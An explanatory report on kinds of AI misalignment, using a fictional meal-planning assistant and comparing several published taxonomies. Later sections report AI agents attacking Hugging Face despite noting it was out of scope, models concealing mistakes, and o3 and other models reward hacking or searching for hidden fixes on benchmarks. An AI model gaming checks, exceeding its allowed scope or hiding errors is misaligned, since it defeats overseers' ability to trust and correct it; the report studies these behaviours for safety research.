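# Three kinds of AI misalignment: specification error, value disagreement and preference change

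## What misalignment is measured against

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want, or what it ought to do for them. Misalignment is failure at this. Researchers use both words loosely, partly because a system can fall short of what people want in different ways. The example of an invented household illustrates three of these ways.

Ruth and Daniel live with Ruth's father, Leo, and use an AI assistant that plans the family's meals and orders the groceries. Leo has lost weight after an illness, so they want everyone to eat enough. The developer has turned that wish into a score that rises with the calories each person gets, up to a daily quota, and falls with the cost. Within two weeks, the assistant is planning meal-replacement shakes for every meal, which nobody in the house wanted but which earn a nearly perfect score.

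After the developer repairs the score, the assistant faces a disagreement within the family. Ruth wants no animal products on the table, Daniel follows a diet of meat and eggs, and both want the household to share one dinner. The assistant has recorded both sets of wishes correctly, but no dinner can satisfy them all.

Leo's preferences change over several months. In January he wanted the slow stews he grew up with. The assistant kept suggesting spiced noodles, which the shop delivers quickly, and Leo sometimes accepted out of politeness. By June he asks for noodles and leaves stew on the plate. The assistant now gives him what he wants, but it is harder to say whether it has served him well, because he would have objected in January and its suggestions helped change his mind.

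Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what must conform and to what. The definitions they collect differ widely on the second question. Some name human values, others the goals of the designers, and others the norms of a community of users. A system's alignment target is whatever it is supposed to conform to. The household example suggests that a charge of misalignment has to specify which target is meant (calories, or meals worth eating), whose it is (Ruth's or Daniel's), and as of when (January or June). *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) also calls for specifying whose target is meant. Without these details nobody can check the charge, because the same menu can meet one target and fail another.

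*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes alignment, in broad terms, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes alike. Two functions help distinguish the three failures. $U_{p,t}(x)$ is how good person $p$ considers outcome $x$ at time $t$, and $R(x)$ is the score that the system learns to maximize.

- In a *specification error*, the person and the time are settled, and $R$ ranks outcomes differently from $U_{p,t}$. The calorie score puts a week of shakes at the top and everyone in the house puts it near the bottom. The target is given, and the developer has conveyed it badly.
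- In a *value disagreement*, the time is settled but $U_{\text{Ruth},t}$ and $U_{\text{Daniel},t}$ conflict, and the system has to produce one outcome for both. Better measurement of either person does not help, because the conflict remains when the assistant knows each view exactly.
- In a *preference change*, the person is settled and the target moves: $U_{\text{Leo},\text{January}}$ and $U_{\text{Leo},\text{June}}$ rank the same dinners differently. The cause may be the system, or illness, or age, or a new friend who likes noodles.

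Preference drift is gradual preference change. Here, the term refers to changes in people's preferences, not in a model's own goals. Published taxonomies of misalignment also divide the problem in other ways, and some use the same terms differently.

The oldest well-known statement of the worry, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), fits the shakes best. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that if machines act too fast for anyone to step in once they have started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener traced such results to incomplete communication about the purpose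 between two agencies foreign to each other, which explains the calorie score well. Ruth and Daniel have both told the assistant everything it needs to know, but they want different things, so there is no single purpose that "we" desire. Leo's desires change over time, and Wiener doesn't say whether the machine should serve the earlier or the later ones.

### From a wish to a score

Economists and lawyers worked on a version of the alignment problem before computer scientists did. In the principal–agent problem, an agent has to pursue the objectives and interests of a principal, which in AI as in law means a person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. *Positive AI* (2023) treats this as an earlier study of alignment. Ruth's household has at least three principals, and the assistant's developer is arguably a fourth. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observed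 that technical discussion had mostly pictured one person directing one system, which leaves out households like Ruth's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) instead starts with several parties, including society, and treats alignment as calibration among their differing preferences, goals and needs.

Even with one principal, somebody has to turn a wish into something a computer can work with. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries actions, receives a number in return, and learns to get higher numbers. The rule that determines the numbers is the reward function. The family's calorie score is a reward function, and it is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

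Developers use proxies because thorough checking is expensive. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of a cleaning robot whose evaluators look only for visible dirt and never under the furniture. A robot trained on their verdicts can earn full marks in a filthy room. A proxy can fail more seriously when it leaves out most of what the principal cares about. *Truthful AI* (2021) imagines a system whose objective is to maximise its principal's bank balance. The principal has other concerns besides money, and would disapprove if the system stole from other people's accounts, but the objective registers neither fact. (Where a system scores well through an unintended shortcut of this sort, researchers speak of reward hacking.)

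Developers of chat assistants often learn the reward function from human preferences instead of writing it by hand, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to predict which of two new outputs people would pick. The developer then trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

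RLHF would probably have spared the household the shakes, because Ruth would have picked a week of ordinary dinners over a week of shakes. The reward model is still a proxy with its own errors, and it depends on whose choices it was trained on and when they were collected. If it is trained on both Ruth's and Daniel's choices, it produces a single score that doesn't show that they disagree. If the developer collected Leo's choices in January, the score reflects what he preferred then.

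### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

"What Daniel wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers six things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. Later writers have used his list. The six can differ even for a single request. Suppose Daniel has high blood pressure, and on Monday he types "double the bacon" into the meal assistant.

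An assistant aligned with a user's instructions does exactly what he asks. If he tells it to double his usual bacon order, and the shop has since replaced the usual packet with a five-kilogram catering box, it orders two boxes. Gabriel illustrates the danger of this literalism with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally.

An assistant that aligns with Daniel's intentions works out that he has guests on Sunday and adds a few rashers to the order. This is much harder, and Gabriel thinks it may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what a phrase implies. Success also doesn't guarantee a good result, because people form intentions based on bad information, and some of them intend harm.

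Preferences can be revealed or informed. Daniel's revealed preferences are the ones his behaviour shows. He tells his doctor that he is cutting down but buys bacon every week, so the assistant keeps it in stock. This target is appealing because the data can be observed. But Gabriel, drawing on earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, points out that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. Daniel may love bacon, buy it from habit or buy it for Leo, and his receipts fit all three explanations. His informed preferences are what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, for instance if he had opened the test results in his inbox. To serve these, the assistant has to correct the preferences it observes, which requires more than any observation can supply. The correction may not protect him either. Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that full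 information and sound reasoning are compatible with any end, including a self-destructive one, so Daniel may read the results and still want the bacon.

His interests are what is good for him, whether or not he wants it, which here means less salt. Gabriel notes that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept health, security and social relationships as parts of it. But something can be in a person's interest without being theirs by right, and Gabriel gives theft as an example. In the household, charging Daniel's groceries to Leo's pension without asking would serve Daniel's interest. An assistant aligned with values would refuse, because on this last reading it does what it morally ought to do, by the standards of an individual or a society.

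The choice among these targets changes what counts as an error. Ten kilograms of bacon match Daniel's instruction but not his intention, so the delivery is a specification error only if intention was the target. Any of these targets also requires saying whose it is and when. Instructions, intentions and preferences all belong to a particular person on a particular day. Interests seem steadier, but Gabriel grants that an account based on them still needs some way to trade off one person's claims against another's. He also argues that aligning a system with values would in practice mean aligning it with some set of beliefs about value, and people hold different ones. Ruth's wish to have no bacon in the house at all is therefore still relevant.

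### Bad outcomes and hindsight

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives reasons not to skip this work and judge a system by what happens. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, or through effects that lie outside the system, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Suppose the repaired assistant orders spinach, which everyone asked for, and a contamination that nobody could have known about makes the family ill. The outcome is bad, but the assistant did what its principals wanted. If instead the delivery van breaks down in the week of the shakes and the three of them eat happily at a neighbour's, the assistant's plan was still misaligned.

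Großmann's deeper complaint is that nobody can observe intentions directly, and that the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result that the user would have endorsed. This makes intentions easy to reconstruct afterwards. If people may decide what they intended once they know the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended. "Misalignment" then becomes a name for failure in general, and no evidence could count against a claim of it. He points to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of that year, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a test based on consequences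 would reclassify the same act as misalignment decades afterwards, and it is unclear how long such a test should wait. Some writers do use "misalignment" in this broader sense, for behaviour that harms society, and Großmann asks people to keep the two senses distinct.

Current practice in the industry partly follows the narrower sense. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on its models' behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The published cases include models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. Such behaviour meets the definition whether or not it hurts anyone. But the definition includes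 several targets, and they can conflict, as when following a user's instruction would violate a safety constraint.

Sometimes there is a record that the target was in place before the damage, so no one has to reconstruct it afterwards. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent's output included "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", and the agent continued with the attack.

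The household left less of a record of what it wanted. Nobody had told the assistant "no shakes", but a target can exist before anyone writes it down. A strict reader of Großmann might still conclude that the family invented its objection later. One rough test is to imagine showing the family the plan before the groceries arrive, along with everything anyone could have known then. They would have refused the shakes and accepted the spinach. This test uses the loosest of Großmann's four meanings, what the user would have endorsed, so it depends on people honestly imagining that they don't know the result.

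Großmann's rule also gives no single answer about Leo, because it requires a target fixed in advance and the verdict depends on when the target is fixed. In January, he would have said no to six months of noodles. In June, he says he is glad of them, but the suggestions being judged helped form that opinion. Using only his January preferences would hold him to tastes he no longer has.

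## How writers have divided the problem

Specification error, value disagreement and preference change are one way to classify AI misalignment. Other writers have divided the problem for different purposes, such as splitting the work between engineers and philosophers, or identifying the part most likely to end in catastrophe. Their categories overlap only partly, so a failure that is central to one writer's definition may fall outside another's.

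### Encoding values and choosing them

Gabriel divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it should. His examples of technical problems include chatbots that ended up promoting abusive content after talking freely with the public, systems that earn reward in ways nobody intended, and the difficulty of evaluating a system far more capable than its evaluators. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode.

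Gabriel separates the technical problem from the normative one because solving the first can't settle the second. Some researchers had hoped to avoid specifying values by having a system learn good conduct from examples. Gabriel answers that somebody still has to choose the examples, which means deciding who counts as a moral expert or whether data on everyone's behaviour should include that of sociopaths. His answer relies on the philosophical distinction between facts and values. A record of what people do and believe doesn't establish what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. Gabriel doesn't conclude that engineers and philosophers can work apart, and he doubts the "simple thesis" that developers could solve the technical problem first and load in the values later.

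Other papers have kept both the division and the doubt. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts them from Gabriel and gives the example that data about one target may be more expensive or less reliable than data about another. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) goes further and proposes considering from the outset how much computation a moral ideal requires when choosing one, since a system will often have to approximate it.

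In these terms, the shakes are a technical failure, and the dinner that can't please both Ruth and Daniel is a normative problem. Leo's noodles are harder to place, but one could split the case into a technical part and a normative part. An assistant that learned from Leo's choices in January is working from outdated data, which sounds technical. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes this problem as especially pressing for methods that train on a fixed set of human choices. The same paper treats whether AI should align with a person's earlier or later preference as a normative challenge.

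Dividing the work between choosing values and encoding them leaves out preference change. This division assumes that people settle on the values and engineers then encode them. In Leo's case influence also runs the other way, because what the engineers encoded in January helped to produce what he wants in June. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to preference-based alignment in general, arguing that the target of alignment is neither fixed nor independent of the system. A system that does well at satisfying the preferences people express may have respected their choices or shaped the wants it goes on to satisfy, and its satisfaction score would be the same either way.

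Gabriel mentions preference change, but treats it as a kind of error. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to want less, and concludes that their preferences are a poor guide to what they deserve. At the end of his paper he warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may too. These remarks help when a preference is mistaken, but they don't help much with an old man who has come to like noodles, since neither his old preference nor his new one is clearly a mistake.

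### Good motives and damaged values

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition of alignment, on which a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible and still gets things wrong. Suppose the meal assistant buys Ruth apples because it mistakenly believes she wants them, when she would much rather have oranges. Christiano would count it as aligned because it was trying to get what she wanted. Learning more about Ruth would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned.

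Christiano wanted a term for the problem he considered most urgent, which he expected to need quite different techniques from the rest. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied by comparing two ways to divide the work. One is to define the behaviour one wants and then work out how to obtain it, which is close to Gabriel's division. The other, Christiano's, is to build a system that is trying to help and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred Christiano's division because the mistakes a well-motivated system would still make seemed much less likely to include anything like human extinction.

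Christiano's definition counts only some specification errors as misalignment. An assistant that maximises a calorie score isn't trying to do what Ruth wants, so it is misaligned. Another assistant might be trying to do what she wants but misread "everyone should eat enough" and order the same shakes. Christiano would call that one aligned but mistaken. The family couldn't tell from the menu which assistant they had, although the second would presumably change its order once they complained.

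The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the definition moved some crucial problems out of alignment and made them look less important. These problems were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. He also described how a system with good motives could itself damage people's values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them things more addictive than today's video games and social media. It might also answer a user's sincere moral question with an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

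That system could count as aligned by Christiano's definition. He agreed that the danger was real, but saw it as even further from alignment than other safety problems were, and thought it deserved its own name and field of study. He preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve. Dai thought this wording took a side in a philosophical dispute. He pointed out that mathematicians don't merely have preferences about how their beliefs will develop; most of them want their beliefs to be true. If there are also truths about value, a user can be wrong about how his own values ought to develop, and a system that helps him develop them as he likes may be helping him into error. Christiano objected to Dai's word "corruption", which he said people hear as a demand that values not change.

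Some of the disagreement was about the word "wants". Dai had read it as what the operator wants now, or thinks he wants. Christiano meant an idealised version, which is hard to define, and said that for him adding "truly" was only emphasis. This narrows the disagreement. A system that argues Leo out of something he cares about, by means he would reject if he understood them, has failed to give him what he wants in the idealised sense. But if it was trying to, it is still aligned by Christiano's definition. Dai pointed to a wider definition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, which covers whatever it takes for such systems to have good results. The same system would fail by that standard. Dai eventually said he would be content to call the wide field "beneficial AI" and keep "alignment" for the narrow problem,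 if everyone else did too.

Christiano and Dai did not agree on how much the remaining problem, how society's values change, matters. Christiano guessed that work on it was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on motives. Dai thought the two risks were comparable, and observed that about twenty people were working full time on motives and, as far as he knew, nobody was working full time on changes in values. These were rough personal estimates, and the headcount is long out of date. Christiano conceded that a definition is a poor way to rank research, but he kept his ranking.

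Neither of them was addressing a case like Ruth and Daniel's. The definition refers to one operator and doesn't cover what a system should try to do when it has two who want incompatible dinners.

### Who decides, and who can check

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that an AI system has no values of its own, only objectives that people gave it. He therefore looks for the source of misalignment in the relationship between the system and the people who delegate tasks to it, rather than in motives. He uses the principal–agent problem from economics, in which an agent can fail a principal because their incentives conflict or, even when their incentives are identical, because one knows something the other doesn't. LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes.

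- The *objectives axis* is about how accurately the system's formal objective captures the principal's real goal. His main example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, and the software instead predicts where crime will occur, using arrest records. Those records partly measure where the police have been. Extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which the software then treats as evidence that the area needs more patrols.
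- The *information axis* is about how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. A principal may be unable to see how the system operates, may not know its abilities before handing over a task, or may have no way of establishing whether a result is what was wanted.
- The *principals axis* is about how many people have a claim on the system and how far they differ. LaCroix separates "shareholders", by which he means developers, companies, regulators and users, from "stakeholders", the people whom the system affects. He expects the most serious failures where these are different people.

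He prefers axes for a practical reason. Asking under what conditions misalignment arises, he argues, can show which institutions might address it, while saying that alignment has a normative dimension gives nobody a way to decide which values should guide a system. Regulators and liability rules can address objectives; audits and incident reports can address information; and public consultation can address whose interests count. He calls the axes orthogonal, meaning only that progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on another. In practice they interact. For instance, consulting more people can make it harder to write down any objective.

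LaCroix infers from this interaction that both the information gaps and the conflicts between principals should grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. He calls this a scaling hypothesis. He contrasts general-purpose chat models with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow goal that is easy to formalise and comparatively few people with competing claims on it. He presents the hypothesis as a structural claim and supports it with examples, not measurements.

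He also argues that the technical and normative parts of the division Gabriel uses both belong to the objectives axis, because the normative part sets the target and the technical part implements it. The division therefore, he says, "collapses multiple structurally distinct problems into a single dimension". In his view, failures of information and conflicts between principals come from causes such as institutional secrecy and unequal power, and are neither technical difficulties nor moral disagreements.

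This criticism of Gabriel is unconvincing about the principals. Gabriel's normative part includes who has the right to choose the principles, and he names this as one of the two major difficulties for aligning AI with values. LaCroix says the two-part division assumes there are correct values to be found, but Gabriel says the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, and he calls the problem political. LaCroix's own formal definition doesn't keep the principals separate either. It lists two sources of misalignment, unequal information and an objective that departs from the true objective of the "principal(s)", and includes conflict between principals only through the bracketed plural.

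LaCroix has a better case on information. Some of what he means fits into Gabriel's technical part, which includes evaluating systems more capable than their evaluators. But suppose the meal assistant's developer keeps the calorie score secret, and the family can't find out why shakes keep arriving or whom to complain to. A better encoding might remove the shakes, but neither that nor a better choice of values by the developer would let the family inspect or challenge the next score, so the two-part division has no natural place for this problem.

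LaCroix's axis also merges two things that Gabriel keeps apart. Suppose Leo lives alone and his assistant serves him badly. The developer may have decided to follow his instructions and ignore his health, which is a doubtful target. Or the developer may have chosen a reasonable target, protecting his health, but conveyed it badly by measuring his health poorly. LaCroix's account puts both cases on the objectives axis. Identifying specification errors requires distinguishing them, because the term applies only once the target is settled.

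LaCroix treats change over time as something that happens along all the axes rather than as a separate axis. He warns that solutions which assume a fixed objective, a stable information environment or a uniform principal will eventually fail, and he wants systems that people can correct as their understanding of their values changes. In his policing example, the feedback loop changes the data but not what anyone wants.

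### Moving targets and competing ideals

Großmann is the only one of these writers who gives change its own category. He argues that a harmful outcome can't by itself prove misalignment, then asks whether human values could provide a target to test systems against. He finds three problems. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is determining what people actually want and what a system's actions will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes. He uses these distinctions to support his claim that alignment is not well defined.

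Großmann gives two causes for the dynamic problem. Social norms change with culture, institutions and material conditions, as views about gender and acceptable speech have over a few decades, and AI systems may also change them. He calls this second cause "performative target shift", borrowing from research on predictions that change what they predict. He suggests that people who interact widely with AI may gradually become more willing to accept AI systems acting on their own.

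His terms are easy to confuse with the ones used for the household. He calls all three "specification problems", but they don't include the sort of error that produced the shakes. He discusses that error later, when he argues that training optimises imperfect proxies. His normative problem also covers more than disagreement between people. He mentions researchers who removed unwanted gender associations from a language model's representation of words. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". To do this, they had to judge which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning, and they would have had to do so even if nobody had disputed the judgement.

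The epistemic problem is broader still, because it includes ignorance about the world. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same help could now assist someone who wants to do harm. This risk does not depend on a badly conveyed target or a change in anyone's preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related argument that any fixed encoding of values, however good at first, will misfit the new situations that advanced AI creates. The paper treats this separately from the plurality of human values. That comes close to separating change over time from disagreement, but the change is in the situation and not necessarily in anyone's preferences.

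While the other writers mostly classify the difficulties of alignment, Jha and colleagues classify what people mean by it. They find three ideals in the research literature. Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and anything less than fully competent output counts against it. Under *social judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* concerns whether future systems with abilities beyond our own would pursue effects that people don't want and resist attempts to stop them. The ideals also differ in what has to be aligned. Task reliability applies to measurable behaviour, social judiciousness to a deployed system in its social context, and takeover avoidance to the goal that a very capable system is pursuing.

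Jha and colleagues separate these ideals because work towards one can set back another. For example, language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present false statements as facts. Researchers who worry about misinformation have good reason to want fewer hallucinations. Those who worry about an AI takeover may object to the same work, or accept it only alongside specific safeguards, because it makes models more competent, and a more competent system with bad goals could be better at evading oversight. Jha and colleagues haven't measured this trade-off, but they propose studying how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may serve several ideals at once. Their argument still shows why a law that requires an "alignment" audit should name the ideal, since an audit for demographic bias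 has little in common with a test of whether a model can copy itself.

Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover. They say researchers who give it low priority do so because they find it implausible. Unlike Ruth and Daniel's disagreement about values, this dispute is about facts, though it may also involve disagreements about method.

### Where error, disagreement and change fit

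The table shows where the three household failures fit in each scheme. "Missing" means that the scheme has no category for the failure, even if the writer mentions an example of it. The last column lists topics the writer includes that are not in themselves error, disagreement or change.

| Scheme | Specification error | Value disagreement | Preference change | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel: technical and normative parts | Technical part | Normative part | Missing; stale data looks technical, and the choice between earlier and later preferences looks normative | Choosing the right kind of target for one person |
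| Christiano: motives | Split; the wrong motive is misalignment, a false belief about what the operator wants is not | Missing; the definition has a single operator | Excluded on purpose, as a separate problem | Competence in general |
| LaCroix: objectives, information, principals | Objectives axis | Principals axis | Missing; change can affect every axis | Information axis |
| Großmann: normative, epistemic and dynamic problems | Outside the three, under training on proxies; overlaps with the epistemic problem | Normative problem | Dynamic problem | Ignorance of consequences |
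| Jha and colleagues: three ideals | Mainly task reliability, also takeover avoidance | Missing; implicit in the choice of a social standard | Missing; manipulation appears as a social harm | Conflict between the ideals themselves |

None of the five divides the problem into exactly these three kinds. Großmann comes nearest, since he discusses all three failures, but he places proxies in a different part of his argument and puts the epistemic problem where one might expect specification error. Gabriel and LaCroix both separate error from disagreement, roughly as the examples of the shakes and the shared dinner do, so this report adds only preference change to their divisions. The placements for Christiano and for Jha and colleagues are mostly this report's reconstruction. Christiano was isolating one problem and didn't need to sort the others. Each of Jha and colleagues' ideals could suffer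 from all three failures, because developers can word an intention badly, disagree about it, or change their minds.

Even a more elaborate scheme can omit time. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) uses four dimensions: the behaviour that people want from a system, the normative concept behind it (such as values, moral judgements or social norms), the methods for modelling and evaluating it, and the theory that justifies these choices. None of these covers time, so a researcher could fill in all four for Leo without recording whether the answers came from January or June.

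LaCroix's information axis, in turn, shows a gap in the threefold division. Suppose the score matches what the family wants, they all agree, and nobody's tastes are changing. Ruth still can't tell whether the stock cubes contain beef fat. If the assistant has been avoiding beef fat, her ignorance has done no harm at dinner, though she has reason to dislike depending on luck. If it hasn't, something has already gone wrong, and her ignorance explains why nobody noticed. In cases like this, unequal information lets another failure continue, but it isn't a fourth mismatch between the system and what people want.

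But LaCroix also uses this axis for what researchers call inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Even if developers choose a sound objective and the system does well on it in training, the system may competently pursue something else in unfamiliar conditions. That mismatch is between the objective and the system, so it falls outside specification error, which covers only the earlier step from the target to the objective.

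It can be hard to say which step failed, as with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the output Großmann quotes, an agent said the attack was out of scope but also gave reasons for continuing: the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. Neither a dispute over the scope nor a change of mind about it seems to explain this. On its own, the output fits two other explanations. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than staying within bounds, which would be a specification error, or the training objective may have been sound and the agents learned something else from it.

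## Specification error: the target is given but badly conveyed

Calling a failure a specification error assumes that there is one target, that the people concerned accept it, and that it stays the same while the system works. The week of shakes meets these conditions, since Ruth, Daniel and Leo all wanted dinners worth eating and none of them changed their minds.

### Three ways to miss a settled target

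The calorie score is a wrong specification, and exploiting a wrong specification is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but some use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses it for exploits aimed at the measuring mechanism itself.

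A specification can also be correct but still fit goals the developer didn't intend. Suppose the developer scraps the calorie score and trains the assistant on Ruth's approvals of its menus, collected over one winter. Ruth approves good dinners, and that winter they all happen to be hot. An assistant that has learned to plan hot dinners would match her approvals all winter, but then plan stew for a July heatwave. This is goal misgeneralisation, which Großmann describes as a model behaving competently in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal.

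Goal misgeneralisation is a borderline case of specification error. Ruth's winter approvals fit both goals equally well, so the data didn't convey which one she meant, and the fault lies in the specification. If she had also approved plenty of summer salads, the data would have ruled out "serve something hot". An assistant that learned that goal anyway would show a fault in the training process, which would be a failure of inner alignment rather than a specification error. The distinction is blurry in practice because no finite set of examples excludes every rival goal.

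A system can also represent the intention correctly and not act on it. Early cases of reward hacking looked like ignorance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to work. But a modern language model can usually describe what its users want. After OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted.

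Whether o3's behaviour is a specification error depends, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, on whether training rewarded it. If o3 picked it up from a sound objective, it isn't a specification error. What o3 knows doesn't affect this, just as the calorie score would still be wrong if the assistant could explain why families dislike shakes. METR leans towards the view that training rewarded the behaviour, because o3 earns no reward for its scores on METR's tasks, so the cheating is evidence of something that was rewarded earlier, in training. Nobody can confirm this without seeing the training. But o3's answers suggest that explaining the intention more clearly won't be enough, because o3 could already state it.

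### What an omitted attribute costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, the harm from leaving something out of an objective has no limit.

Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's true utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy for $U$ that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy until it is as close as possible to its maximum.

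If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could still lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the process would not have settled.

In a small example, the household has 10 units of money and effort to divide between the quantity of food, $x$, and its taste, $y$. The true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy is $\sqrt{x}$.

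| Division $(x, y)$ | Proxy, $\sqrt{x}$ | True value, $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split is best because it is the only one where a small shift in either direction gains nothing. The proxy is highest at (10, 0), where the family gets about 29% less than it could have had. An assistant that starts from (1, 9) helps at first, since the family is short of food, and somebody who checked on it halfway would be pleased. The last step, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), is the most wasteful, adding 0.16 to the proxy while reducing the true value by 0.84.

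The damage stops at 3.16 because taste can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on unlimited harm requires two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility $u$, the states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet this condition. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility to that level or below.

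Suppose that $y$ is the household's bank balance and the true value is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. An even split of the 10 units gives about −0.01. The proxy's optimum gives about −1 if the bank allows no overdraft, about −148 with an overdraft of 5 units, and about −22,000 with an overdraft of 10. The proxy is the same in each case, but a larger overdraft lets the assistant spend more of the balance, which the proxy omits.

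The theorem concerns a robot that optimises indefinitely in a world where the things people want compete for resources. Real systems often stop earlier, and some of the things a specification omits don't compete with anything for resources. The proof also assumes a single person whose utility function never changes.

Later experiments on language models showed a similar curve. Großmann cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned reward model and measured the results against a gold standard. As optimisation grew stronger, performance on the gold standard first rose and then fell. He also cites a formal result from 2022 by Skalse and colleagues, that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. These results are old for this field. The newer evidence comes mostly from agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on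 their own, and mostly concerns programming tasks judged by test suites.

### Reward hacking in current models

In 2025 METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks. The model cheated far more often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* lists 39 cases in 128 runs, including all 21 runs of one task. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to exploit and perhaps gave the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench problems were also harder.

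Later studies also find that models cheat when tasks are hard or impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks whose tests could not be passed honestly, so any pass meant the model had cheated, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard problems from large software projects and removed every trace of the official fix from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled, though such searches were rare on easy problems. Gui counts a search as cheating even though there was nothing to find, which seems fair for measuring a tendency to cheat but would overstate the number of tasks on which cheating succeeds.

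These tests are designed to tempt models, so their rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary work. Thaman's benchmark is closer to ordinary work because an honest solution was available. It gave 13 models realistic jobs with several steps, such as analysing a log file, and made shortcuts available. The models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Some models that almost never took them on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

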